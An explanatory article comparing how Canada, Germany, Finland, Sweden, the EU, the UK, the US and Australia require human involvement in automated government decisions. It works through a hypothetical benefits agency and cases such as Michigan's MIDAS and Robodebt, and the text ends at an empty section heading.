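# Human-in-the-loop requirements for automated government decisions

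## What does it mean to keep a human in an automated government decision?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must take part in a decision before it takes effect, even if software has done most of the analysis. Governments adopt such rules when they use software to assess benefit claims and visa applications, rate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or flag suspected fraud. Some rules reserve the final decision for an official. Others require only that a person check the result or be able to reverse it. Laws also differ on which decisions must involve a person.

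Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, that require or recommend some human role when public bodies use algorithms. He reads them as an attempted compromise in which governments get the accuracy and consistency they expect from software while keeping an official's ability to respond to the person whose case it is.

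General law mostly does not yet address automated government decisions. In the United Kingdom, a legal charity's register listed 55 algorithmic tools used in administrative decisions as of 2025, according to the Public Law Project's *public law litigation in the automated state*. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), which covers England and Wales, includes a project on automated decision-making. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the commission chose the subject because public law developed to hold human officials to account and no specific legal framework governs the state's use of automated decisions. New Zealand, which also has no overarching law, began its own review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

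### Decisions, systems and discretion

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, that affects a person's rights, privileges or interests. This wording is close to that of Canadian federal policy. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025, refers to decisions that an authorised official makes under an Act of Parliament or the Crown's own powers. The government's companion *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing a benefit application, admitting someone to the country, appointing a public servant, authorising a medicine and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. Opening an investigation counts even though it has not yet taken anything from the person. Research and programme evaluation do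 not count as administrative decisions.

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision or helps an official make one. Under the Canadian guide, a decision is partly automated whenever the system gives the officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer then decides alone. The guide excludes software that merely applies a clear statutory test, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software replaces no judgement. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), from Australia's federal complaints body, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, uses a broader definition that includes systems that calculate a payment from a formula in legislation. The broader definition is probably better for thinking about human review, because a wrong birth date in a database produces a wrong refusal even when the age limit is clear.

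Discretion is an official's freedom under the law to weigh the circumstances of a case instead of applying a fixed rule. The wording of a statute usually shows where it exists. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists provisions under which an official "may" do something, must choose among several options, or must judge whether someone is a "fit and proper person". Once the facts are established, the official still has to decide how much weight to give each one. For example, an agency that must refuse any claim lodged after 30 days only needs to check the dates, but if it may accept a late claim for good reason, someone has to judge whether the reason is good enough.

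Officials who deal directly with the public are supposed to treat everyone alike, which calls for rules, and to respond to each person's situation, which calls for discretion. Green draws on a long literature about these officials to argue that there is no objectively correct balance between the two. Software shifts the balance towards rules, and a human-in-the-loop requirement is partly an attempt to restore discretion.

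### The decision chain

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. Its system flags 12,000 of them for refusal, and an official spends 10 minutes on each flagged claim before deciding it. These reviews take 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. The other 88,000 claims go through without an official looking at them.

A claim passes through several steps, and software can do some or all of the work at each.

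The agency first gathers data. The claimant fills in a form, and the system pulls in wage records, tax data and perhaps another agency's files, matching them by name and date of birth. A bad match puts somebody else's earnings on the claim. The system then sorts or scores the case, for instance by estimating the probability that the claimant is ineligible, and drafts a recommendation based on the result.

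Scoring a case and recommending what to do about it are separate steps. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a public employment service. The software predicts whether a job seeker will find work within three months, and then recommends whether to fund a training course. Later events can prove the prediction right or wrong, but the recommendation also depends on what the service is trying to achieve. Given the same prediction, a service that wants the most people in work might make the opposite decision from one that wants to help those with the poorest prospects.

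The next step is the decision itself. In Tschiatschek and colleagues' model, the official who decides may have information that the system lacks, because it was never in the data or because the law forbids the system to process it. The main hope in putting an official at this step is that they will use this information. But the official may also bring prejudices, and the model treats both as information from outside the system.

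After the decision, the agency notifies the claimant, who may ask for a review or appeal to a tribunal. Poor notification caused much of the harm in a Michigan case described in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The state's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. It then charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began taking money from their tax refunds and wages. No person acted at any point, and a claimant who had not seen the message had no practical chance to object.

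### Where the person stands

People can be involved at very different moments.

| Position | When the person acts | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | In each case, before the decision takes effect | An official must approve each of the 12,000 refusals before it goes out |
| On the loop | While the system runs, stepping in only when something looks wrong | A supervisor watches the daily refusal rate and can halt the system |
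| Reviewing afterwards | Once the decision has taken effect | An appeals officer reopens a refusal that the claimant disputes |
| Designing and approving | Before any claim arrives | Managers choose the data and set the score at which the system flags a claim |

Writers do not use the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" consistently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in the loop", including many people whom others would place "on the loop". They deliberately include people who merely rubber-stamp the output, because they want to study the law as it is and the law often puts such people in place.

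The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind because a person can still stop the output before it does any damage (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). An appeals officer intervenes too late to do that. By the time a refused claimant wins an appeal, the rent may be months overdue, and claimants who never appeal get no review.

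The people who design and approve the system are the easiest to overlook because they never see a case, but their choices can matter more than anything the reviewing official does. If the benefits agency's managers lowered the score at which the system flags a claim, the number of flags might rise from 12,000 to 20,000, and the same staff would have 6 minutes for each claim instead of 10. Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators overlook these people when they define the loop too narrowly. In their example of a lift, the human operator disappeared long ago if the task is moving the car up and down, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Whether the benefits agency has a human in the loop similarly depends on whether the task includes choosing which claims to review, since officials decide only the claims that the system flags.

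Tschiatschek and colleagues treat the designers and the reviewing officials as two centres of power that can work against each other. Designers choose an algorithm to achieve a public goal, but they lose control of the result if the officials who apply it may depart from it freely. Limiting departures to a small share of cases does not fully restore that control. The paper proves that designers can still pick the wrong algorithm if they ignore what officials will do with it.

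### Written rules and learned patterns

In a rule-based system, people write the rules in advance, such as a rule that the software refuses a claim if household income exceeds a set amount. A machine-learned system derives its decision pattern from data, such as several years of past claims and their outcomes, and nobody writes the pattern down. Many working systems combine the two. For example, a machine-learned model may give each claim a fraud score, and a written rule then determines which scores lead to an interview.

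An official can check a written rule against the statute, but a learned score has no such text to check. Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes in his lecture *AI and Public Law* that in older statistical models people chose the variables and could say how much each one explained. Learning algorithms find their own patterns and do not produce results in that form. The official in the benefits agency may see that a claim scored 0.83 but not why, and then has to look for an error in the claimant's papers without knowing which paper matters.

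Some learned models stay fixed after training, while others keep learning from new cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says in its definition of an AI system that systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment", and the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes this definition. If a model keeps learning, the version that scores claims in December may differ from the one managers approved in January, and an official who has come to know its weaknesses may find that they have changed. A fixed model can also become incorrect as benefit rules and claimants' lives change.

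### Why require a person at all

One reason to keep a human is legal authority, because a statute gives a power to a particular office-holder. Administrative law, as Sales summarises it, forbids that person to "fetter" a discretion (bind it in advance with a rigid rule) or delegate it improperly. In Australia, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, states that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make a decision under an Act. The provision must also name, by position, someone with ultimate responsibility, and the law then usually treats the system's decisions as that person's own. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no definitive guidance from the courts on whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and told agencies to avoid automating discretions until they had taken outside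 legal advice.

People also want someone to judge individual circumstances. In the data, a claimant who missed an interview because she was in hospital looks like any other claimant who missed one. In August 2025 Australia's ombudsman reported that job seekers' income support had been cancelled automatically, without consideration of their circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* describes this as a case where the system was not updated when the law changed. Sales suggests that well-designed software could take better account of individual citizens than rules that handle people by category, though he also warns that the demand for efficiency may crowd out justice for the individual.

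The most familiar reason to keep a human in the decision is to correct errors, and the usual example is Michigan's automated fraud-detection system. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 per cent of the system's fraud findings wrong when no person was involved, and 44 per cent wrong when a person had reviewed them. The difference does not measure the effect of review alone, because the claims that reached a reviewer may have differed from those that did not. The 44 per cent error rate also suggests that review is a weak safeguard, and reviewers often defer to the system.

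Some errors are very hard to detect in a single case. If the benefits system flags disabled claimants too often, each refusal may look defensible, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them. Someone on the loop, who sees the totals, has a better chance of noticing it than an official with 10 minutes and one file.

Respect for the person affected is a different kind of reason, because it can apply even if the software makes no mistakes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software takes alone, and *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) traces that restriction to a wish to protect people from being treated as mere objects. Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of the argument from respect. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, a view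 that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom they cite, rejects as "neo-Luddite". In the weaker version, the human shows respect by making possible a hearing, attention to context and a chance to contest the result. An official who always agrees with the machine therefore still adds something under the strong version, but very little under the weaker one.

Finally, a person can be held responsible for explaining the refusal, putting it right and bearing the consequences if it was unlawful. Crootof and colleagues consider this legitimate only when the person had the power, information, judgement and time to decide otherwise. They also list other motives for keeping a human involved, including slowing a fast process, preserving jobs and using the person's presence as proof that the government did something.

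A safeguard can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Naming a department's secretary as the decision-maker supplies legal authority and a responsible person, but the secretary will not read any of the 12,000 files. An official who courteously phones every claimant before a refusal goes out, but cannot change it, may leave people feeling respected without correcting any errors. Wide freedom to depart from the system lets officials respond to hardship, but claimants in identical circumstances may then get different answers. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify what the person is meant to do, because otherwise nobody can test whether adding one has worked.

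## Which government decisions must a human make?

Lawmakers have used four main techniques to determine which decisions need a human. Canada's federal government bases the requirement on how serious the decision is. Finland and Germany base it mainly on whether the law leaves the official any discretion. European data protection law gives the affected person a right against decisions made by software alone, and the EU's AI Act places duties on those who build and use certain systems.

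Tests of seriousness and tests of discretion can give opposite answers for the same claim. If an agency refuses someone subsistence payments because their income is above a fixed limit, the decision is very serious but involves no discretion. An official would have to make it under a test of seriousness, but software could issue it under a test of discretion.

### By how serious the decision is

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, sorts systems into four impact levels. The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows systems at levels I and II to make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must intervene at specific points in the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human".

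| Impact level | Share of the maximum score | Typical effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | A human |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to increase transparency, strengthen accountability for senior officials, and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*, a Canadian company's compliance framework. The amended directive still appears to require more human involvement at higher levels. Government guidance from May 2026 lists human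 involvement among the requirements that increase with the level. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper from November, also describes the rule for the two highest levels as it stood before the amendment, but it cites the 2023 text.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from before the amendment, was more specific about what people should do. At the lower levels, they would take part in quality assurance and could override the system. At the higher levels, they would also check its decisions and recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would have to document overrides and use them to find faults. Because this was a proposal, it is better evidence of what officials found missing in the 2023 rule than of what departments must do now.

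Each department works out the level itself with a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to manage the risks, such as consulting people, keeping audit trails and offering a way to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those 77 points takes 15 per cent off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

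Suppose the benefits agency, which handles 100,000 claims a year, has a risk score of 95. That is 56 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at level III, so an official must make every final decision, including the 88,000 approvals that nobody looks at now. At 10 minutes a claim, this would take nearly 17,000 hours a year instead of 2,000, or about eight full-time jobs instead of one. But if the agency also earns 62 of the 77 points for managing risk, its score drops to about 81, or 48 per cent, which puts the system at level II and lets it make final decisions without an official. By the same arithmetic, any risk score between about 87 and 99 can drop to level II. An agency can therefore avoid having officials make the decisions by consulting widely and keeping good records, even though neither involves anyone examining an individual claim.

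The score also depends on much more than the harm a decision might do. The questions about impact and type of decision together carry 60 points, about 36 per cent of the total. A system with the worst answers to all of them would still be at level II unless it scored points elsewhere, for example because it uses sensitive data or because nobody can explain its algorithm. The guidance also tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer, so a department can get a lower score by understanding its system poorly. But departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final results, which lets outsiders challenge the answers.

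A machine-learning model that helps organise officers' workload in Canada's Employment Insurance programme scored 30 for risk under an earlier version of the questionnaire, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. This put it at level I, the lowest, where the department did not need a peer review or a public notice. The model's effect on any one person may well be small, although people whose files are placed last wait longer.

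Canada's visa triage system has a moderate rating (level II), so the directive would have allowed the software to refuse applicants. Its designers chose a stricter rule. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) reports that the software can find an applicant eligible, but officers make all refusals. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a similar rule, under which the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. Such rules are attractive because a wrongful refusal usually hurts the claimant more than a wrongful approval. In a benefits programme, though, a wrongful approval can leave the claimant a year later with a debt they cannot repay.

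The directive does not cover all federal decisions. According to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope, it applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which is excluded by the agency's founding statute. The directive does not apply to systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. National security systems are also exempt, though in the guide the government urges departments to comply as far as they can. A covered department can apply for an exception to a particular requirement if it explains why it cannot comply.

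### By whether the law leaves discretion

Germany's general rule, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, has been in force since 2017 and applies regardless of how serious a decision is. It lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor what German lawyers call a margin of assessment. Discretion concerns the outcome, such as whether to waive a repayment. An authority has a margin of assessment where the courts largely let it judge whether a legal condition is met, as with many examination marks. Courts fully review how authorities apply most other vague statutory terms, so a word like "adequate" does not by itself rule out automation.

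Parliament can also make exceptions to the general rule for particular fields, as it has for benefits. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code drops the test of discretion and permits full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. Tax offices work under a similar rule. An authority that automates benefit decisions must still take account of relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automatic process would miss. If a claimant writes that she missed an interview because she was in hospital, the authority should therefore consider her explanation, even if the form has no box for it.

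Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee and the Parliamentary Ombudsman's office had criticised the legal basis on which agencies, including the tax administration, were automating decisions. An authority may now decide a matter automatically if no part of it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official at the benefits agency could record that a claimant had a good reason for filing late, and the software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision.

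The Finnish rules set two further limits. People must write the processing rules in advance, so a machine-learned model cannot make the decision. Anyone who receives an automatic decision must also be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct it, unless the decision gave them everything they asked for.

Sweden has no such conditions. Its Administrative Procedure Act of 2017, in force since July 2018, lists automation as one way of reaching a decision, alongside a decision by one official or by several together. Agencies must still be objective, investigate each case properly and give reasons, so the limits on automation come from duties that apply to every decision. This is flexible, but each agency must decide for itself whether its software can meet those duties in a case that needs judgement, and a mistake may come to light only when someone appeals.

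One advantage of the discretion test over Canada's score is that a lawyer can look for the answer in the statute instead of adding up points. The test also fits the old principle that an official with a discretion must actually exercise it. But it doesn't protect claimants when a data-matching error puts another person's earnings on their claim, because refusing the claim then involves no discretion. Finland's correction procedure can fix the mistake, but only for claimants who notice it and ask for a correction.

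The German and Finnish rules also cover only decisions that software completes. Neither rule prevents an official from consulting a machine-learned score before exercising discretion. This is a big gap, because officials are likely to be most tempted to use a score when the statute gives them little guidance.

### By giving the affected person a right

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the third exception, since a benefits agency has no contract with its claimants and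 someone who depends on the money can hardly refuse consent. The Finnish and German rules can therefore also provide the legal authority that Article 22 requires.

The limits are tighter for sensitive information such as health data. An organisation may base a fully automated decision on it only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest (*The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2025).

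The word "solely" excludes many automated systems from the rules. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, divides an automated decision into processing personal data, profiling the person and making the decision. The special rules apply only if no person is meaningfully involved. *The European Union general data protection regulation* notes that most systems supplement human judgement and so appear to fall outside the provision. Its predecessor, in a 1995 directive, had been a "dead letter", and the paper expected little more of Article 22. That now looks too pessimistic, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling brings some scoring systems within the article even though somebody else formally decides.

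Whether a rule about automated decisions protects someone can depend on which step counts as the decision. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. *When is a decision automated?* describes how the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory and opaque. The Home Office argued in its defence that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. If that is right, the rule does not protect an applicant whom the tool marked as high-risk because of his nationality, since an officer refused the visa.

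The benefits agency's 12,000 refusals fall outside Article 22 as long as the officials' review is meaningful. Its 88,000 approvals have legal effects and no human involvement, so on a literal reading of the article they need an authorising law, even though few applicants would object to being approved.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU's GDPR but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The law firm considers this change, together with looser rules on reusing personal data, the most material departure from the GDPR since Brexit.

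*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains the new structure. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Such decisions are now lawful by default, although Article 22B keeps restrictions on those that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

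A British benefits agency could therefore let software refuse all 12,000 claims, if it had the legal power to do so and met the conditions for any health data. An official would review a refusal only if the claimant asked. If one in twenty did, officials would review 600 files a year and nobody would look at the other 11,400. The reviews would take 100 hours, compared with 2,000 hours today.

*Unequal Uncertainty* reports that critics of the new rules find them ambiguous and argue that they encourage token human involvement. An organisation that puts an official into the process, and can call the official's role meaningful, no longer has to provide the four safeguards. Organisations had a similar incentive under the old Article 22, because human involvement let them avoid a general prohibition. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is revising its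 guidance, and the impact assessment for its draft, ICO (2026), mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### By duties on the system and its user

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who develop and use "high-risk" systems, whether or not anyone has complained. These systems include AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* presents the Act as a response to the need for more comprehensive oversight than the GDPR had established.

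Article 14 requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that this assessment must describe how they will carry out human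 oversight.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act generally requires a person to approve each decision. Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a supervisor who watches the refusal rate and can halt the system might sometimes be enough. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can relax this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

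The AI Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so these duties would apply to a machine-learned eligibility score but normally not to a program that applies an income limit. Finland's rule lets software decide by written rules but not with learned models. For a Finnish agency subject to both, the Act's duties would therefore mainly affect the systems that advise its officials. The Act also exempts some AI that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

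None of these high-risk duties applies to the benefits agency yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The original proposal for a delay tied the new date to the availability of technical standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for systems of this kind. The EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, said it would enter into force on 27 July. Etemad gives December 2027 as the new start date for the high-risk duties. Until then, any requirement for human involvement in European benefit decisions comes from the GDPR and national law.

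### Measures in the United States and Australia

The United States has no general federal statute on which government decisions a human must make. The White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

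This combines Canada's focus on how serious a decision is with the AI Act's duties on the user, but it does not reserve the final decision for a person. Much also depends on the word "principal", because an agency might argue that a fraud score was only one of several things its official considered, and so keep the system out of the high-impact class. The memorandum also does not govern state agencies acting under their own programmes, though states run many of the benefit systems that have gone wrong, including Michigan's.

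New York State's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, originally set a much stricter rule for state agencies. It barred them from using automated systems to deliver public assistance, or to make decisions that affect people's rights or welfare, without continuing and meaningful human review. Amendments agreed with the governor in early 2025 cut this rule back and moved the law's focus to an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of the tools the state uses in employment decisions. The 2024 text is therefore probably no longer a sound basis for claiming that New York generally requires human review.

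In Australia, software may make a government decision only if an Act of Parliament expressly authorises it, so dozens of separate statutes determine which decisions a human must make. An authorising provision may cover every decision under an Act or only the simplest ones, and Parliament can add a right to have a person reconsider the result.

In 2023, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully raised debts against benefit recipients by averaging their annual income. Robodebt shows the risk of using discretion as the only test for which decisions need a human, because the averaging was a simple calculation that required no judgment and the rule itself was wrong. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the federal Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. A private member's bill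 of September 2026 also addresses the subject, but it does not bind agencies unless Parliament passes it.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must include key details about their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025). People will be able to learn from these policies that software is involved, but the change does not require a human to make the decision.

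### One benefits agency under each rule

The table applies each rule separately to the agency's 100,000 claims, but in practice several may apply at once. For example, a Swedish agency must satisfy both the GDPR and Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act.

| Rule | What the software may do alone | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, levels I and II | Approve and refuse claims | Nothing in each case |
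| Canada, levels III and IV | Score claims and recommend an outcome | Make the final decision on all 100,000 |
| Finland | Approve and refuse claims under rules that people wrote in advance | Assess anything that needs individual consideration, such as the reason for a late claim |
| Germany, general Act | Decide if a legal provision permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | Decide all other claims |
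| Germany, social benefits | Decide claims that give no reason for individual handling | Handle the claims that do |
| Sweden | Approve and refuse claims | Nothing specific, though the agency's general duties may call for an official |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decide if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards | Otherwise, take a meaningful part in each decision |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Approve and refuse claims, subject to stricter conditions for health data | Intervene when a claimant asks |
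| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Score or decide claims, if other law allows it | Oversee the system, with the power to disregard its output or stop it |
| US memorandum M-25-21, if the agency were federal | Score or decide claims, if other law allows it | Provide suitable oversight and handle appeals |
| Australia | Decide if an Act expressly allows it | Decide all other claims, and take ultimate responsibility for the automated ones |

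## At which points in the process does the human have to step in?

A rule can require an official to make the final decision and still leave open how much the software decides first. A benefits agency, for example, could ask officials to check the data before the software sorts the claims, or to weigh each of its recommendations. Officials might handle only the refusals, or only the claims that the software cannot settle. They could also sign every decision before it takes effect, or hear appeals afterwards. The stage at which officials step in affects which errors they can catch.

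### Before the software sorts the claims

An official who steps in at the start can correct bad data before it affects the score. If a faulty match has put somebody else's wages on a claim, the official can check names and dates of birth and remove those wages. Officials who review the claim later see only a claimant who seems to earn too much. But an early check cannot catch errors that occur later in the process, such as the software applying an outdated income limit.

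Finnish law also allows officials to make the judgement first and leave the software to finish. In some situations, the corrections unit at Finnish Customs sends the customer an official's proposed decision, and the software confirms it if the customer accepts or does not reply by the deadline. A customer who never sees the proposal loses the chance to object, as many people did in Michigan, but in the Finnish process an official has at least examined the case.

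A person may act even earlier, by approving the rules before any application arrives. For *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, Nalbandian (2021) interviewed immigration officials about a pilot that automated part of the assessment of visitor visas. Visa officers vetted the rules for automatic approval. A director general then formally approved them and became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility finding the system issued. Reviewers at this stage can catch a rule that is wrong for everyone, but they are much less likely to catch a sound rule that gives a bad result in one unusual case.

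### At the recommendation

An official who receives a recommendation can add missing facts, such as a claimant's hospital stay, but cannot reconsider claims that the software never forwarded.

It also matters whether officials see the software's advice before they form a view. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, tries to keep that advice separate from its officers' judgment. According to the impact assessment analysed in *Is This Not Enough?*, visa officers do not know the triage rules and do not receive the system's analysis. This makes the software less likely to sway them, but it also prevents them from checking its output for errors, such as a score based on the wrong person's records.

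The department takes a similar approach with a tool that looks for patterns in confirmed cases of fraud. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, says the department uses these patterns to identify applications that may need further verification. The department does not pass the tool's results directly to the officers who decide, although an officer may still guess why a file needed extra checks.

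### Only for refusals

Canada and Finland both let software say yes and leave almost all refusals to officials.

The Canadian visitor visa system started in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and has covered all other countries since 2022. As Nalbandian describes the pilot, officer-written rules first pick out complex applications, such as those involving a possible criminal record or a child who is travelling alone and needs a consent letter, and send them straight to an officer. Machine-learned rules then sort the rest into three tiers. The software finds applicants in the simplest tier eligible, meaning that they meet the visa programme's requirements, while officers assess eligibility in the other two. Officers also check every applicant's admissibility, which covers matters such as security, criminal record and health, and make the final decision.

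IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software can complete the whole approval: electronic travel authorisations, which most visa-exempt travellers need before they fly to Canada, and emergency travel for Ukrainians. Officers wrote all the rules for both. Across the department, automation that uses data analytics has assessed more than 7 million applications, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

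Finnish Customs issued about 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and software alone made about 98 per cent of them. If Customs does not accept a declaration or application, it hears the customer and an official decides. The exceptions are that the software may reject a request to cancel an import declaration and may close a case that has lapsed because the customer did not act by a deadline. Officials could hardly check all 13.4 million automated decisions, since even one minute for each would take more than 220,000 hours.

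The case for automating only favourable decisions is fairly strong. People who get what they asked for seldom want a hearing, and officials can spend the time they save on harder files. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system made eligibility assessments for simple applications 87 per cent faster.

But an agency has to define "favourable" strictly. If the benefits agency grants a claimant two-thirds of the amount she asked for, its software may record the decision as an approval even though she sees it as a refusal. The corrections unit at Finnish Customs avoids this by automating only decisions that grant everything the applicant requested. Customs also generally does not automate decisions that concern other parties. A benefits agency would need a similar limit for child support, where accepting one parent's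 claim means charging the other.

Another weakness is that errors in the approvals may go unnoticed. As a check, officers in Canada's pilot received 10 per cent of the applications in the simplest tier each day without knowing that the software had already found the applicants eligible. Up to February 2020, the officers and the software agreed 99 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the software was consistent with the officers, but weaker evidence that it was right, because it had learned from officers' past decisions and could have picked up their mistakes. The sample also could not reveal applicants whom the software should have cleared but did not.

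If the benefits agency matched that rate, an official would have refused 1 per cent of its 88,000 approvals, or 880 a year. Checking a 10 per cent sample would uncover about 88 of them. The other 792 or so claimants would keep receiving money until something else exposed the mistake, and some would then have to pay it back.

Automatic approval may also lead officials to see every remaining file as a likely refusal, because they know the software has already taken out the easy approvals. The Canadian department trains its officers not to draw that conclusion. In the programme for visitor records, which let people extend their stay, officers still approve most of the applications the tool sends them, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The blind sample probably helps too, since it mixes applications the software has cleared into the officers'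 ordinary work.

Delays can also harm applicants. *Is This Not Enough?* analysed about 3,200 Reddit posts on Canadian immigration, roughly 5 per cent of which dealt with visitor visas. The applicants included someone with a time-sensitive job offer and a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth. The department's assessment had rated the system's impact on rights and freedoms as little to none. The posts do not prove that triage delayed anyone, and Reddit users are not a representative sample. Still, an approval that arrived after the birth would help that family much less, and a rule about who may refuse an application does not prevent such delays.

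### Only for cases the software cannot settle

An agency can instead send officials the claims for which the software's uncertainty exceeds a threshold set by its designers. The software gives no answer on those claims. If 5,000 of the benefits agency's claims exceed the threshold, officials decide them, and the software approves or refuses the other 95,000 on its own.

When the software refers uncertain cases to officials, they spend their time where their judgement probably adds the most. But the software will miss some of the worst cases, because its uncertainty depends on how clearly the data point one way, and clear data can be false. For example, a claimant with somebody else's wages on her record looks plainly ineligible, so the software would refuse her with high confidence.

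Canada's officer-written rules avoid part of this problem because they refer certain applications to an officer no matter how confident the model would have been. The benefits agency could do the same, for example, for every claimant whose wage record came from another agency's files. It could also require an official for every refusal and use the uncertainty threshold only to decide which approvals need review.

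### Before the decision takes effect

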